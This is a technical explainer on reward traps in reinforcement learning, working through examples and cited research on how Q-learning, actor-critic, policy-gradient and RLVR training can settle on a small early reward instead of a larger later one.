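where V(s′) is the highest estimate in the next state, G′ is the λ-return from that state, and λ lies between 0 and 1. On the first completed trip every V is still zero, so the λ-return at the fork is 10(γλ)⁹. That is 2.4 at λ = 0.9, which already beats going left, but only 0.13 at λ = 0.65, the value Che and colleagues used on Atari games. *Eligibility traces* achieve much the same effect during the episode. The agent keeps a fading record of its recent choices, and each new error corrects all of them at once, with a weight that shrinks by γλ per step.

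Longer returns are noisier and also include the effects of the agent's own mistakes. When an exploring agent steps right at the start but randomly leaves the branch three steps later, its five-step return is 0, even if its estimates further along the branch are perfect.

### Unreliable follow-through

The average of such returns is the *on-policy value*: what an action is worth given how the agent now behaves afterwards, exploration and mistakes included. If the agent continues right with probability p at each of the nine later decisions, going right at the start is worth

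10(γp)⁹

This exceeds 1 only when γp is above about 0.774. Since p multiplies γ at every step, any chance that the agent fails to continue acts as extra discounting. An agent with γ = 0.99 that continues with probability 0.95 at each step values the larger reward as if γ were about 0.94. Its effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 17.

Whether this matters depends on the learning rule. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) with the maximum over actions, as if the agent would never explore again. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes Q-learning as a special case of Expected Sarsa, which averages the next state's value estimates over a policy the designer chooses. If that policy is greedy, the average becomes a maximum.

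The next table gives the value of going right for an agent whose greedy action is right at every decision on the branch, so p = 1 − ε/2.

| ε | p | SARSA, γ = 1 | SARSA, γ = 0.95 | Q-learning, γ = 1 | Q-learning, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 6.30 | 10 | 6.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 6.30 | 3.97 | 10 | 6.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 2.32 | 1.46 | 10 | 6.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.85 | 10 | 6.30 |
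| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 10 | 6.30 |

At ε = 0.5, SARSA prefers left even without discounting. This preference is correct for an agent that keeps exploring half the time, because it completes the right branch too rarely to make going right worthwhile. It becomes a mistake if the designer turns exploration off after training, because the agent would then collect 10 by going right. Training longer at ε = 0.5 doesn't change the preference.

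Lowering ε helps if the designer does it slowly. At first the later estimates are all zero, so the agent breaks ties at random and p is 0.5, which makes going right worth 0.01 at γ = 0.95. Practice on the branch raises p, but the agent gets that practice only when it explores at the fork. If ε drops to nearly zero before p has risen, the agent keeps going left, even though left was the better choice only while p was low.

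Slippery ice has a different effect because the environment causes the failures. No policy can avoid them, so they belong in the value under both learning rules.

Many modern algorithms are closer to SARSA here. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the *actor*, alongside value estimates, the *critic*. As Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) note in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, the critic learns with a variant of SARSA, so its value estimates depend on what the current actor would do next.

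### Overestimates get corrected and underestimates persist

An agent mostly collects data about the actions it already prefers. Suppose it learns from completed returns with a learning rate of 0.5, and its current estimates are 6.3 for right and 1 for left. Each failed trip halves the estimate for right, so three in a row reduce it to 0.79 and make left the greedy action. One successful trip would make right the greedy action again, but a success takes about 32 episodes on average with ε = 0.1, about 210 with ε = 0.01, and never happens with ε = 0.

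Suppose instead that the error had raised the estimate for left to 8. The agent would go left, receive 1, and lower the estimate to 4.5, so right would be the greedy action again after a single episode.

In 2001, Denrell and March called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may avoid all stoves and never find out that most are cold. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes it as a self-reinforcing loop in which too few samples lead to a wrong valuation, which leads to even fewer samples.

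Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that an agent can underestimate an option just by sampling it less often after poor payoffs, even if it never avoids the option completely. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise just one more. The average of all the draws has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

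The bias arises because later draws dilute a good first average more than a bad one. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more draws, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more. Denrell proves that the bias appears for any payoff distribution with a finite mean whenever a higher first average leads to a larger second sample. It also appears when the learner gives recent payoffs more weight, as it does with a fixed learning rate.

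Learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly make correct estimates on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half of them still end up too pessimistic. This bias disappears with enough further samples, so an agent that keeps exploring will eventually correct its estimate for the right branch. However, an agent that reduces ε on a fixed schedule may stop sampling while the estimate is still too low.

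### Taking a maximum, and guarding against it

Q-learning also has a bias in the opposite direction. Its target contains a maximum, and the highest of several noisy estimates is often high because of its noise. If M actions have the same true value and their errors are independent and uniform between −τ and τ, the maximum is too high by

τ(M − 1)/(M + 1)

on average. That is τ/3 for two actions and 7τ/9 for eight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) demonstrates that this *maximisation bias* can arise from estimation errors of any kind, including those a neural network makes in a task with no randomness. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimates back to earlier states.

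In the two-branch example, this bias favours the larger reward. Going left ends the episode, so its target contains no maximum, while going right leads to nine more decisions where noise can inflate the estimates. The bias makes a trap worse when the noisy choices are near the small reward instead.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested both cases in a tiny environment. One action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with eight actions, each of which gives a random reward drawn uniformly from μ − 1 to μ + 1. Ending the episode at once is better when μ = −0.1, but going on is better when μ = +0.1, which makes the immediate exit a very small trap.

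The experiment compared Q-learning with *Double Q-learning*, which keeps two separate tables and uses one to choose the next action and the other to value it. An action overvalued in one table usually isn't overvalued in the other, so this removes the overestimation and tends to produce underestimation. With μ = −0.1, both methods found the better policy, and Double Q-learning found it sooner. With μ = +0.1, Q-learning was the fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on the worse policy.

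DDQN, the usual neural-network version of double Q-learning, only partly corrects overestimation because its second estimate comes from an older copy of the same network. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the errors of the two copies are still correlated. They trained two sets of estimates on different samples, which reduced overestimation further and gave higher scores than DDQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

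Actor-critic methods such as SAC and TD3 go further and deliberately aim low. They train two critics and use the smaller of the two estimates as the target. Suppose this makes the next-state estimate too low by an amount b at each of the nine later decisions on the right branch. The estimate at the fork is then

10γ⁹ − b(γ + γ² + … + γ⁹) = 6.30 − 7.03b

at γ = 0.95. Left wins once b exceeds about 0.75, even though the true values along the branch lie between 6.3 and 10. The estimate for left contains no bootstrapping, so the pessimism doesn't touch it. A uniform habit of caution therefore lowers the value of the longer branch much more than the value of the early reward.

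*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example meant to show that subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can reverse an agent's choice, but the arithmetic is wrong. The two actions have true values of 1 and 2, estimation errors of 0.01 and 0.1, and penalties of 0.01 and 0.5. Adding the errors and subtracting the penalties gives 1.0 and 1.6, so the better action still ranks first. Its penalty would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order. The paper's general point still holds, because untried actions are the most uncertain and receive the largest penalties.

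Ciosek and colleagues call the result *pessimistic underexploration*. The critic gives a low estimate of every action's value, and that estimate may peak in the wrong place. The actor then concentrates its choices around the peak, although only actions far from it could reveal the error. SAC's reward for randomness keeps the spread of actions from shrinking to nothing, but doesn't make the agent explore more around a false peak. Ciosek and colleagues' algorithm trains on the pessimistic estimate and chooses exploratory actions with an optimistic one.

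*Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) finds that taking the smaller of two value estimates can lead SAC to settle on worse actions in tasks with discrete actions. *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics* (2021) uses a toy task, *GoldMiner*, in which an agent can get stuck at a local optimum instead of reaching a gold mine worth 4. An agent with two actors visited the better mine more often than an agent with one.

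*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that underestimating an action's value is usually less dangerous than overestimating it, because underestimation may only slow improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only seem valuable. That holds as long as the agent keeps collecting data about the actions it underrates. In a reward trap, it may stop collecting that data and so stop improving.

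### A deadlock between actor and critic

An agent that uses neural networks can fail to learn from the larger reward even when that reward is in its data throughout training. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) found this in an almost trivial task. The agent starts at 0 on a line and moves up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. Any step that takes it below 0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

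DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the predecessor of TD3, is an actor-critic algorithm. Its actor outputs one exact action, and training shifts that action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. DDPG failed in about 6% of runs with its usual exploration noise. When Matheron and colleagues instead made 10% of actions completely random, about 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 steps. In every failed run, the actor always moved right by the full 0.1, even though rewarded steps to the left kept appearing in the training data.

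The deadlock can begin before the agent finds any reward, when updates from the untrained critic push the actor to one extreme. If the actor ends up always moving right, the critic learns the on-policy values. A step that crosses 0 immediately is worth 1, and every other step is worth 0 because the actor would move right forever afterwards. The critic's estimate is then flat around the actor's current action, so the actor has no slope to follow and stops changing. The critic is already correct for this actor, so it stops changing too.

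Better data does not free an agent that is already stuck. When Matheron and colleagues replaced the agent's behaviour with the optimal policy after 20,000 steps, the runs that were already stuck stayed stuck. How soon the agent found the reward mattered more. All runs that found it within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600 steps.

The proof assumes a perfectly flat critic. Real networks smooth out the jump from 0 to 1, which often leaves a slope for the actor to follow. This would explain why only 1% of runs failed even though the actor drifted the wrong way in half of them. Using SAC raised the success rate to 100%, as did training the actor towards the best of 100 sampled actions.

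The task gives a reward of either 0 or 1, so it has no small early reward. But the argument extends to a trap if actions have deterministic outcomes and rewards come only at the end of episodes. An action's value then depends only on which reward the actor later reaches and in how many steps, so the critic's estimate is constant over ranges of actions, with jumps between them. An actor that reliably reaches the small reward can be choosing actions within one of these flat regions.

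### Networks that stop learning from new data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found another way an agent can fail to learn from good data. They let a SAC agent collect 100 steps of experience in a task where a simulated four-legged robot learns to run, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone before starting normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered.

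A second experiment tested whether poor data could be the reason. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. The researchers then gave its stored experience to a fresh copy of the same agent, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. So the data was good enough, but the first agent's networks had lost the ability to use it.

Nikishin and colleagues named this the *primacy bias* and attributed it to overfitting on early experience. To fix it, they reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals and kept the stored data. This raised SAC's typical score across a set of control tasks from 501 to 656.

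Later researchers have kept the remedy but changed the explanation. The 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a shift from early overfitting to causes that researchers can measure inside the network, such as units that no longer respond to any input, parameters that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar to one another. The general term is now *loss of plasticity*.

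*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that plasticity loss is greatest very early in training, and finds that noisy observations make it worse. With periodic resets alone, the drop after each reset shrank until it was negligible. The paper also distinguishes plasticity loss, which tends to reduce performance gradually, from instability in bootstrapping, which is catastrophic.

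A long horizon may add to the problem because the targets keep changing. Che and colleagues show that a change in an estimate k steps ahead affects the present target in proportion to γᵏ. At 32 steps, the effect is 21 times as large with γ = 0.99 as with γ = 0.9. A γ high enough for a distant reward to influence the fork also passes back every revision of the estimates in between.

These experiments show that a network can fail to learn from data it already has. An agent in a reward trap seems especially prone to this failure, since it may train on thousands of episodes of the small reward before it sees the large one. However, none of the experiments included a choice between an early reward and a later one, so they don't show how often this failure keeps an agent in a trap.

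### A representation that suits only the branch already taken

*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) proves that an agent can settle on the worse branch even if its network fits its data perfectly. The cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap is harmless until two overlapping features matter at the same time.

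In the basic model, an agent chooses between two branches, S and E. It then observes two of three random numbers, compresses them into a two-dimensional representation, and has to reproduce them. Its return is a fixed base reward minus the squared errors. In branch S, it sees either numbers 1 and 3 or numbers 2 and 3, and in branch E, either numbers 1 and 3 or numbers 1 and 2.

An agent that always chooses S never sees numbers 1 and 2 together. Its best representation gives 1 and 2 the same direction and keeps 3 separate, which causes no error on S. On E, this representation makes the agent confuse 1 with 2 half the time, for an average loss of 1.

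Suppose the base reward is 0 for S and 0.5 for E. With the representation fitted to S, the agent gets 0 from S and −0.5 from E, so it is right to avoid E for now. If it switched to E and refitted the representation, it would get 0.5. This calculation leaves out random noise in the representation, which would lower both returns equally.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The three numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, are uncorrelated, and do not depend on the branch or on which pair the agent sees.
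- The agent uses the same three directions, all of length 1, to compress the numbers and to reproduce them.
- At every moment, the representation is the best possible one for the agent's current mix of branches.
- The agent knows the exact return of each branch under that representation. It changes its probability p of choosing E at the rate p(1−p) times E's return minus S's return.

If E's base reward exceeds S's by δ, with δ between 0 and 1, then always choosing S is stable, although it yields δ less reward than always choosing E with a refitted representation. Always choosing E is also stable, and the agent's starting point determines which of the two it settles on. For δ = 0.5, solving the equations gives a dividing line at p ≈ 0.436, so an agent that starts by choosing E in 40% of episodes ends up never choosing it.

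Ordinary exploration may not be enough to escape. In this model, the trap persists even if the agent must choose E at a fixed minimum rate, as long as that rate is below about 38%. It also persists if the agent learns separate weights for reproducing the numbers, but only with some noise in the representation and for smaller values of δ.

Stored experience can help by keeping E in the training data after the agent has stopped choosing it. Shi and colleagues derive a share of the training weight on E that is sufficient to restore the correct ranking. In their own example, with δ = 0.5, this bound is 87.5%, but the equations for the optimal representation imply that any share above 43.6% is enough.

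They then trained PPO agents on the same task with neural networks that had to learn everything from reward. Four of the 100 agents that started with a low probability of choosing E ended up choosing it more than half the time, compared with all 100 that started with a high probability. When the representation had 64 dimensions instead of two, every agent ended up favouring E, whatever its starting point.

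In the basic model, both branches take the same time, so it is not yet a reward trap. A four-stage version is closer to one. At each stage, the agent can choose S to try to leave for an immediate reward or E to try to advance towards a final one. Agents with two dimensions averaged an undiscounted return of 0.61, compared with 1.67 for agents with 64. Given the agent's own control, leaving had the higher discounted value in all 60 runs with two dimensions, and advancing had the higher value in all 60 runs with 64.

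In a separate test, Shi and colleagues took agents with two dimensions, already trained on the advancing branch, and temporarily started their episodes at all four stages instead of only the first. Final returns improved in all 20 paired comparisons, and the gains lasted after normal starts resumed. Returns also improved in all 20 comparisons when the researchers froze the part of the network that compresses the observations. Those agents learned to make better use of the same imperfect representation, so overlapping features cannot have been the only limit on their returns.

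## How policy-gradient training commits to the early reward

PPO and most reinforcement learning methods for language models are *policy-gradient* methods, which shift action probabilities in the direction that raises the expected return. An agent trained this way can settle for a small early reward even if its action values are exact.

### The pull at each decision

The standard choice is a *softmax policy*, which gives each action a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. With two actions, one score θ is enough. The probability of going right is

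π = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

and one step of gradient ascent on the expected return changes θ in each state by

η · d · π(1−π) · [Q(right) − Q(left)]

Here η is the learning rate, d is the chance that an episode reaches the state, and the action values are on-policy values. The factor π(1−π) is 0.25 when π is 0.5 and shrinks to zero as π approaches 0 or 1.

In the two-branch example with γ = 1 and even odds at every decision, d is 1 at the first one, and the action values there are 1 for left and 10/512 (about 0.02) for right. The gradient toward left is 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245.

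The agent reaches the k-th decision with probability 1/2^(k−1), and going right there is worth 10/2^(10−k). The product is 10/512 for every k, so the pull toward right is about 0.005 at each of the nine later decisions, about fifty times weaker than the pull toward left at the start.

The next table follows the exact updates with a learning rate of 1.

| Updates | Chance of right at the start | Chance of right at each later decision | Pull toward left at the start | Pull toward right at each later decision |
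|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 | 44% | 50.1% | 0.241 | 0.0044 |
| 10 | 13% | 50.7% | 0.112 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 51.6% | 0.011 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52.4% | 0.001 | 0.000015 |

In policy-gradient training, the expected gradient for each later decision on the path to the larger reward is multiplied by the probability that the agent takes that path at the start. As that probability falls, the agent reaches those decisions less often and gets less signal to learn from.

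Going right at the start becomes the better choice only once the agent's probability of continuing at each later decision exceeds 0.774, the same threshold that applied to SARSA because it learns on-policy values. With exact updates, the agent eventually crosses this threshold because the gradient at the later decisions never quite reaches zero. Solving the equations shows that this takes more than 200 billion updates, by which time the chance of going right at the start has fallen to about one in a hundred billion. If the agent instead began with an 80% chance of continuing at each later decision, its chance of going right at the start would increase from the first update.

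### A chain that takes super-exponential time

Earlier work had proved that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients always reaches an optimal policy eventually. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove that "eventually" can be extremely long. Their theorem assumes exact gradients, a policy that starts uniform, episodes that start in every state equally often, and a learning rate η below (1−γ)²/5. For any γ between 0.96 and 1, and a large enough set of states S, there is a problem with at most three actions per state and rewards between −1 and 1 that needs at least

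(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates before the average shortfall in value drops to 0.07. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and do not depend on the problem. The effective horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent, which makes the growth super-exponential.

The problem is a long series of reward traps. Its main states form a chain whose length is proportional to the effective horizon. In each state, the agent can stop for a reward of about 0.5 or continue down the chain, which gives no immediate reward but is always optimal. At the end of the chain, the correct action gives a reward of about 1 and the wrong one about −1.

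Li and colleagues slow learning at the bottom by adding many copies of the final states. An episode rarely visits any particular copy, so the policy needs a number of updates proportional to |S|/η to learn what to do in them. Until then, reaching the bottom is worth less than 0.5, and the policy learns to stop in the states above.

Recovery is slower still with a third action that also pays about 0.5 but has a small chance of jumping further down the chain. After t updates, when the state two places below becomes worth reaching, the probability of continuing has dropped to around 1/t. The third action gains probability first, which pushes the probability of continuing down to around 1/t^1.5. The number of updates needed to recover is proportional to the inverse of that probability. Ignoring constants, if one state takes a million updates, the state two places above it takes a billion, and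 the one two places above that takes about 30 trillion.

This result is an extreme worst case. The theorem requires at least c₃/(1−γ)⁶ states, where c₃ is another unspecified constant, and at γ = 0.99 that is a trillion times c₃. The start distribution is not the cause, though, because episodes begin in every state of the chain.

### Natural policy gradient with exact values

*Natural policy gradient* (NPG) removes the factors that starve the later decisions. With two actions, its update is simply

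η · [Q(right) − Q(left)]

so a state learns at full speed however rarely the agent visits it. With exact values and a learning rate of 1, the tenth decision in the two-branch example moves by 10 on the first update. After two updates, going right at the start is worth 5.3. After three, the agent goes right at the start 94% of the time.

Li and colleagues contrast their bound with an existing guarantee that NPG comes within ε of the optimal value after a number of updates proportional to 1/((1−γ)²ε), regardless of the number of states. For episodes with a fixed length of H steps, Barua and Khodadadian (2026) prove in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* that exact NPG with a learning rate of 1/H needs on the order of H²/ε updates in the worst case, which matches the known upper bound.

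NPG can also work well from samples if the agent can try any action in any state on request, which an agent in a reward trap usually can't do. Given this access, Barua and Khodadadian's version needs about SAH⁴/ε² sampled transitions for S states and A actions, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

### Committing by chance

NPG's speed becomes a weakness when the data come only from the agent's own choices. Suppose the two-branch example is a single choice in which left gives a reward of 1 and right always gives 10. The agent samples one action per update, divides the reward by that action's probability, and adds η times the result to the action's score. The division makes the estimate correct on average.

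Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right and has a learning rate of 1. If it goes left first, the probability of going left again rises to 88%. A second left raises it to 96%, and a third to 98.5%. Multiplying the initial 50% by these and all later probabilities gives a 41% chance that the agent goes left forever, although the reward for going right is ten times as large. A learning rate of 0.1 reduces that chance to about 0.2%.

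Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that sampled NPG can lock onto any action in such one-state problems. They explain this with a *committal rate*. Imagine that the agent samples the same action a at every update, and let t count the updates. The committal rate is the largest α for which

t^α · (1 − π(a))

stays bounded, so it measures how quickly the other actions disappear. A rate of at most 1 for every suboptimal action is necessary for reaching the best action with certainty. If the probability of trying something else shrinks like 1/t, those small chances still add up to infinity and the agent eventually tries it. If it shrinks exponentially, as under NPG, they add up to a finite number, and the agent may never try anything else.

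Plain softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, because the factor 1−π shrinks its updates as the policy approaches certainty. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the method converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, if no two actions have the same average reward. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) obtains the same result for a continuous-time version, but its guarantee of low regret still requires a small learning rate. Neither result rules out the policy spending a very long time near a worse action.

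Mei and colleagues prove that a broad class of algorithms cannot avoid a trade-off between speed and reliability. Without outside information about which action is best, an algorithm can converge faster than 1/t only by accepting some chance of failure. They suggest that this explains why the performance of PPO, which builds on NPG, varies so much across random seeds. Running several independent copies and keeping the best reduces the risk, and the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. However, their analysis assumes rewards without noise, and practical PPO compares each return with a baseline, which can change the outcome.

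### What a baseline changes

A *baseline* is a number that the agent subtracts from each return before updating. It leaves the average gradient unchanged and is usually included to reduce noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline also affects whether the agent commits too soon.

In one experiment, an agent trained with sampled natural policy gradient (NPG) chose between rewards of 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline made both rewards positive, so whichever action the agent took became more likely. The share of 100 runs that ended at the reward of 0 rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the learning rate increased. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, because taking the worse action would then have lowered its probability.

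Lower variance doesn't guarantee a better outcome. With three actions paying 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises variance can lie below 0.7, so the agent may keep reinforcing the second-best action and never switch to the best one. Chung and colleagues prove that with another baseline, which has higher variance, the agent converges to the best action with probability 1.

The most common baseline is the expected return of the current policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline and a suitable learning rate, sampled NPG converges to the best action with probability 1. The variance of the gradient estimates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the improvement must come from less aggressive updates. For problems with several states, the analysis assumes that episodes can start in every state, so it doesn't cover a trap where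 every episode starts at the fork.

In the full two-branch example, this baseline settles near 1 once the agent mostly goes left. A failed trip along the right branch returns 0, so the update makes going right less likely. A baseline can stop an agent from committing to left through bad luck, but going right still isn't worthwhile until the agent has learned to continue along that branch.

### Entropy bonuses and entropy collapse

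*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's choices are:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

A policy's entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action. Many algorithms add an *entropy bonus* to the objective, equal to τ times the entropy. In a two-action state, this changes the last factor of the gradient from the difference in action values to that difference minus τθ. The τθ term counteracts the policy's preference for one action and grows in size as that preference strengthens.

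Suppose the bonus applies only to the first choice in the two-branch example, with τ = 0.3. While the later decisions are at even odds, the chance of going right at the start can't fall below 3.7%. The agent therefore keeps reaching the later decisions, and with exact gradients their probabilities pass 0.774 in under a thousand updates instead of more than 200 billion. With τ = 0.03, the lower limit would be less than one in a hundred trillion. The bonus has to be large enough relative to the early reward to be useful, but a large bonus also changes which policy is optimal.

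Mei and colleagues cite proofs that, with an entropy bonus and exact gradients, the error shrinks exponentially, although the agent converges to the best policy for the objective that includes the bonus. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee beyond policies stored in tables.

In language-model training, researchers track the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Much of this work concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and gives the reward. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes a common pattern called *entropy collapse*, a rapid fall in entropy that makes training less effective. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in one run of a search agent,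 and that the agent stopped exploring during those steps.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes how the process can reinforce itself. It studies GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares every answer with the group's average. If the model is right with probability p and the group has g answers, the expected variance of their rewards is

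p(1−p)(g−1)/g

As in the two-branch calculation, the learning signal disappears as p approaches 0 or 1. When p = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer and provide no signal. The models in this study could still produce correct solutions, but they sampled them less often. The collapse was more severe after longer supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

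*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall in entropy mainly to tokens in answers that score better than expected. *UloRL* (2025) narrows this down to tokens in correct answers that already have a very high probability under the model. In tests on three models, entropy gradually fell under normal training but rose when the researchers left those tokens out of the updates.

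Both low and rising entropy can be warning signs. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply. Suppressing the tokens that would most raise entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those that would most lower it made the collapse happen sooner. Low entropy also doesn't show whether a model is stuck on a poor strategy or has settled on the best one, since it makes confident choices in either case.

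### Evidence that true traps can be rare

In *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, Rubin and Ringel (2026) ask whether the reward function itself contains dead ends. In their tasks, the agent reads a sequence of symbols, writes one token per symbol, and receives a reward of 1 only if the last token is the product of the whole sequence. The simplest case is parity, where the agent determines whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

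In Rubin and Ringel's basic setting, the policy is a table with an entry for each combination of position, current symbol and the agent's previous token. They prove that if the symbols are independent and uniformly random, any deterministic policy can reach a perfect score through single-entry changes that never lower the expected reward. When two situations that need different answers share a token, some other token must be unused. The agent can prepare the entries for that token without changing the expected reward, because no episode reaches them, and then switch to it.

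The proof no longer holds if the symbols are correlated. Rubin and Ringel made each bit repeat the previous one 90% of the time and checked all 1.07 billion policies for parity at length eight. Of 35.3 million local maxima, only 2,432 were true traps, and the rest, more than 99.99%, could be escaped without losing reward. At length four, 8 of 648 local maxima were true traps, or about 1.2%. All the traps were shortcut policies that ignored one or two input positions. The correlation made these shortcuts worth 0.90 or 0.82, well above the 0.5 from guessing.

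The traps were rare, but many starting points led to them, so counting traps greatly understates the chance of falling into one. A search that changed one entry at a time and accepted any change that didn't lower the reward ended in a trap in about one in eight runs.

Policy training can fail even when a task has no traps. On tasks with independent symbols, the one-entry search found a perfect policy in all 268 runs. Training on the exact expected reward, with almost no entropy bonus, succeeded in all 100 runs on parity but in only 40 of 168 on the other tasks. A series of changes that leads to a better policy without lowering the reward can begin at an entry that no episode reaches, where the gradient is exactly zero.

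The two-branch example has the same property. An agent that always goes left can switch all nine later decisions to right without losing reward, then switch the first decision and collect 10. Under Rubin and Ringel's definition, this agent isn't trapped, but exact policy gradient starting from even odds takes more than 200 billion updates to turn around.

In the experiments, random resets, which redrew 2% of the table's entries every ten iterations for part of training, raised the number of perfect runs from 17 to 59 out of 60 on one task and from 23 to 60 out of 60 on another. On the task with the widest view of upcoming symbols, resets raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.94, but none of the 12 runs became perfect.

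Rubin and Ringel also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on sequences of increasing length. With entropy weights up to 0.1, every run scored at chance at length eight. At 0.3, five of eight runs on one five-symbol task and three of eight on another exceeded 95% accuracy, but runs on parity stayed at chance. These weights are 10 to 100 times those normally used, and the researchers warn that weights this large would probably damage a pretrained model.

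The theorem covers only small tables with separate entries for each position, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters throughout a sequence. When Rubin and Ringel used one table for every position, none of 12 searches reached a perfect score, and they confirmed that at least ten ended in true traps. The tasks also give reward only at the end, so the agent never has to give up a small early reward to pursue a larger one. The 99.99% figure comes from parity at a single length and is not an estimate of how often larger models get trapped.

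## Environments built to test for reward traps

Rubin and Ringel could count the traps in their tasks because they could check every policy. Most environments that test for reward traps are small for a similar reason. In a chain of five states, a reader can calculate the optimal policy and see whether an agent took the small reward because it failed to learn that policy or because the small reward is optimal under the objective. Papers often omit this calculation. At γ = 0.99, a common default, the small reward is optimal in some environments but not in others, and in one game the answer differs between two choices that look alike.

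### Chains with a small reward at the start

*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) compares several algorithms on a chain of five states. Moving back from any state returns the agent to the first state and earns a reward of 2. Moving forward earns nothing until the agent reaches the fifth state, where each further forward move earns a reward of 10 and leaves the agent in place. Each move has a one-in-five chance of having the opposite effect.

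A forward move at the start puts the agent one state ahead. If none of the next four moves slips, that lead is worth one extra payment of 10, while going back pays 2 at once. Going forward is therefore better when

10 · 0.8⁴ · γ⁴ > 2, or γ > 0.836

At γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps going back has failed to learn the optimal policy, which averages 3,677 points per 1,000 steps. Q-learning with occasional random actions kept going back. It earned 1,594 points in its first 1,000 steps and 1,602 in its eighth 1,000, close to the 1,603 that an agent would average if it always tried to go back.

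Lack of exploration can't be the whole explanation, because slips also make the agent explore. Even an agent that always tries to go back collects the reward of 10 by accident about once in 3,000 steps. But Strens started both the learning rate and the rate of random actions at 0.02 and lowered them to zero, so each accidental reward moved an estimate at most 2% of the way towards its target.

Strens's method, an early form of posterior sampling, drew a new model each time the agent entered the first state. It earned 3,158 in the first 1,000 steps and 3,643 in the eighth 1,000. A planner that also learned a model but explored by a rule of thumb reached 3,635, so sampling models wasn't essential here.

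In a second task, *Loop*, two five-step circuits share a starting point. One gives a reward of 1 per lap and the other gives 2, but a single wrong action on the better circuit sends the agent back to the start. Because the circuits are the same length, the better one is optimal at every γ above 0. Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions with probabilities that depend on their estimated values, still collected exactly 200 in its second 1,000 steps, equal to 200 laps of the worse circuit. (Strens took this figure from earlier work by Dearden, Friedman and Russell.) Q-learning with occasional random actions, which had got stuck on the chain, reached 399.4 out of 400 by the eighth phase.

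*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a browser demonstration of general learning agents, removes the slips from the chain to test far-sightedness. With example rewards of 5 for going back and 100 for completing a six-step circuit, the circuit yields over three times as much reward per step and has the higher discounted value when γ is above about 0.67. Many such agents choose actions by simulating a fixed number of steps. If that number is below six, the search from the first state doesn't reach the 100, and the agent takes the 5 however high its γ is.

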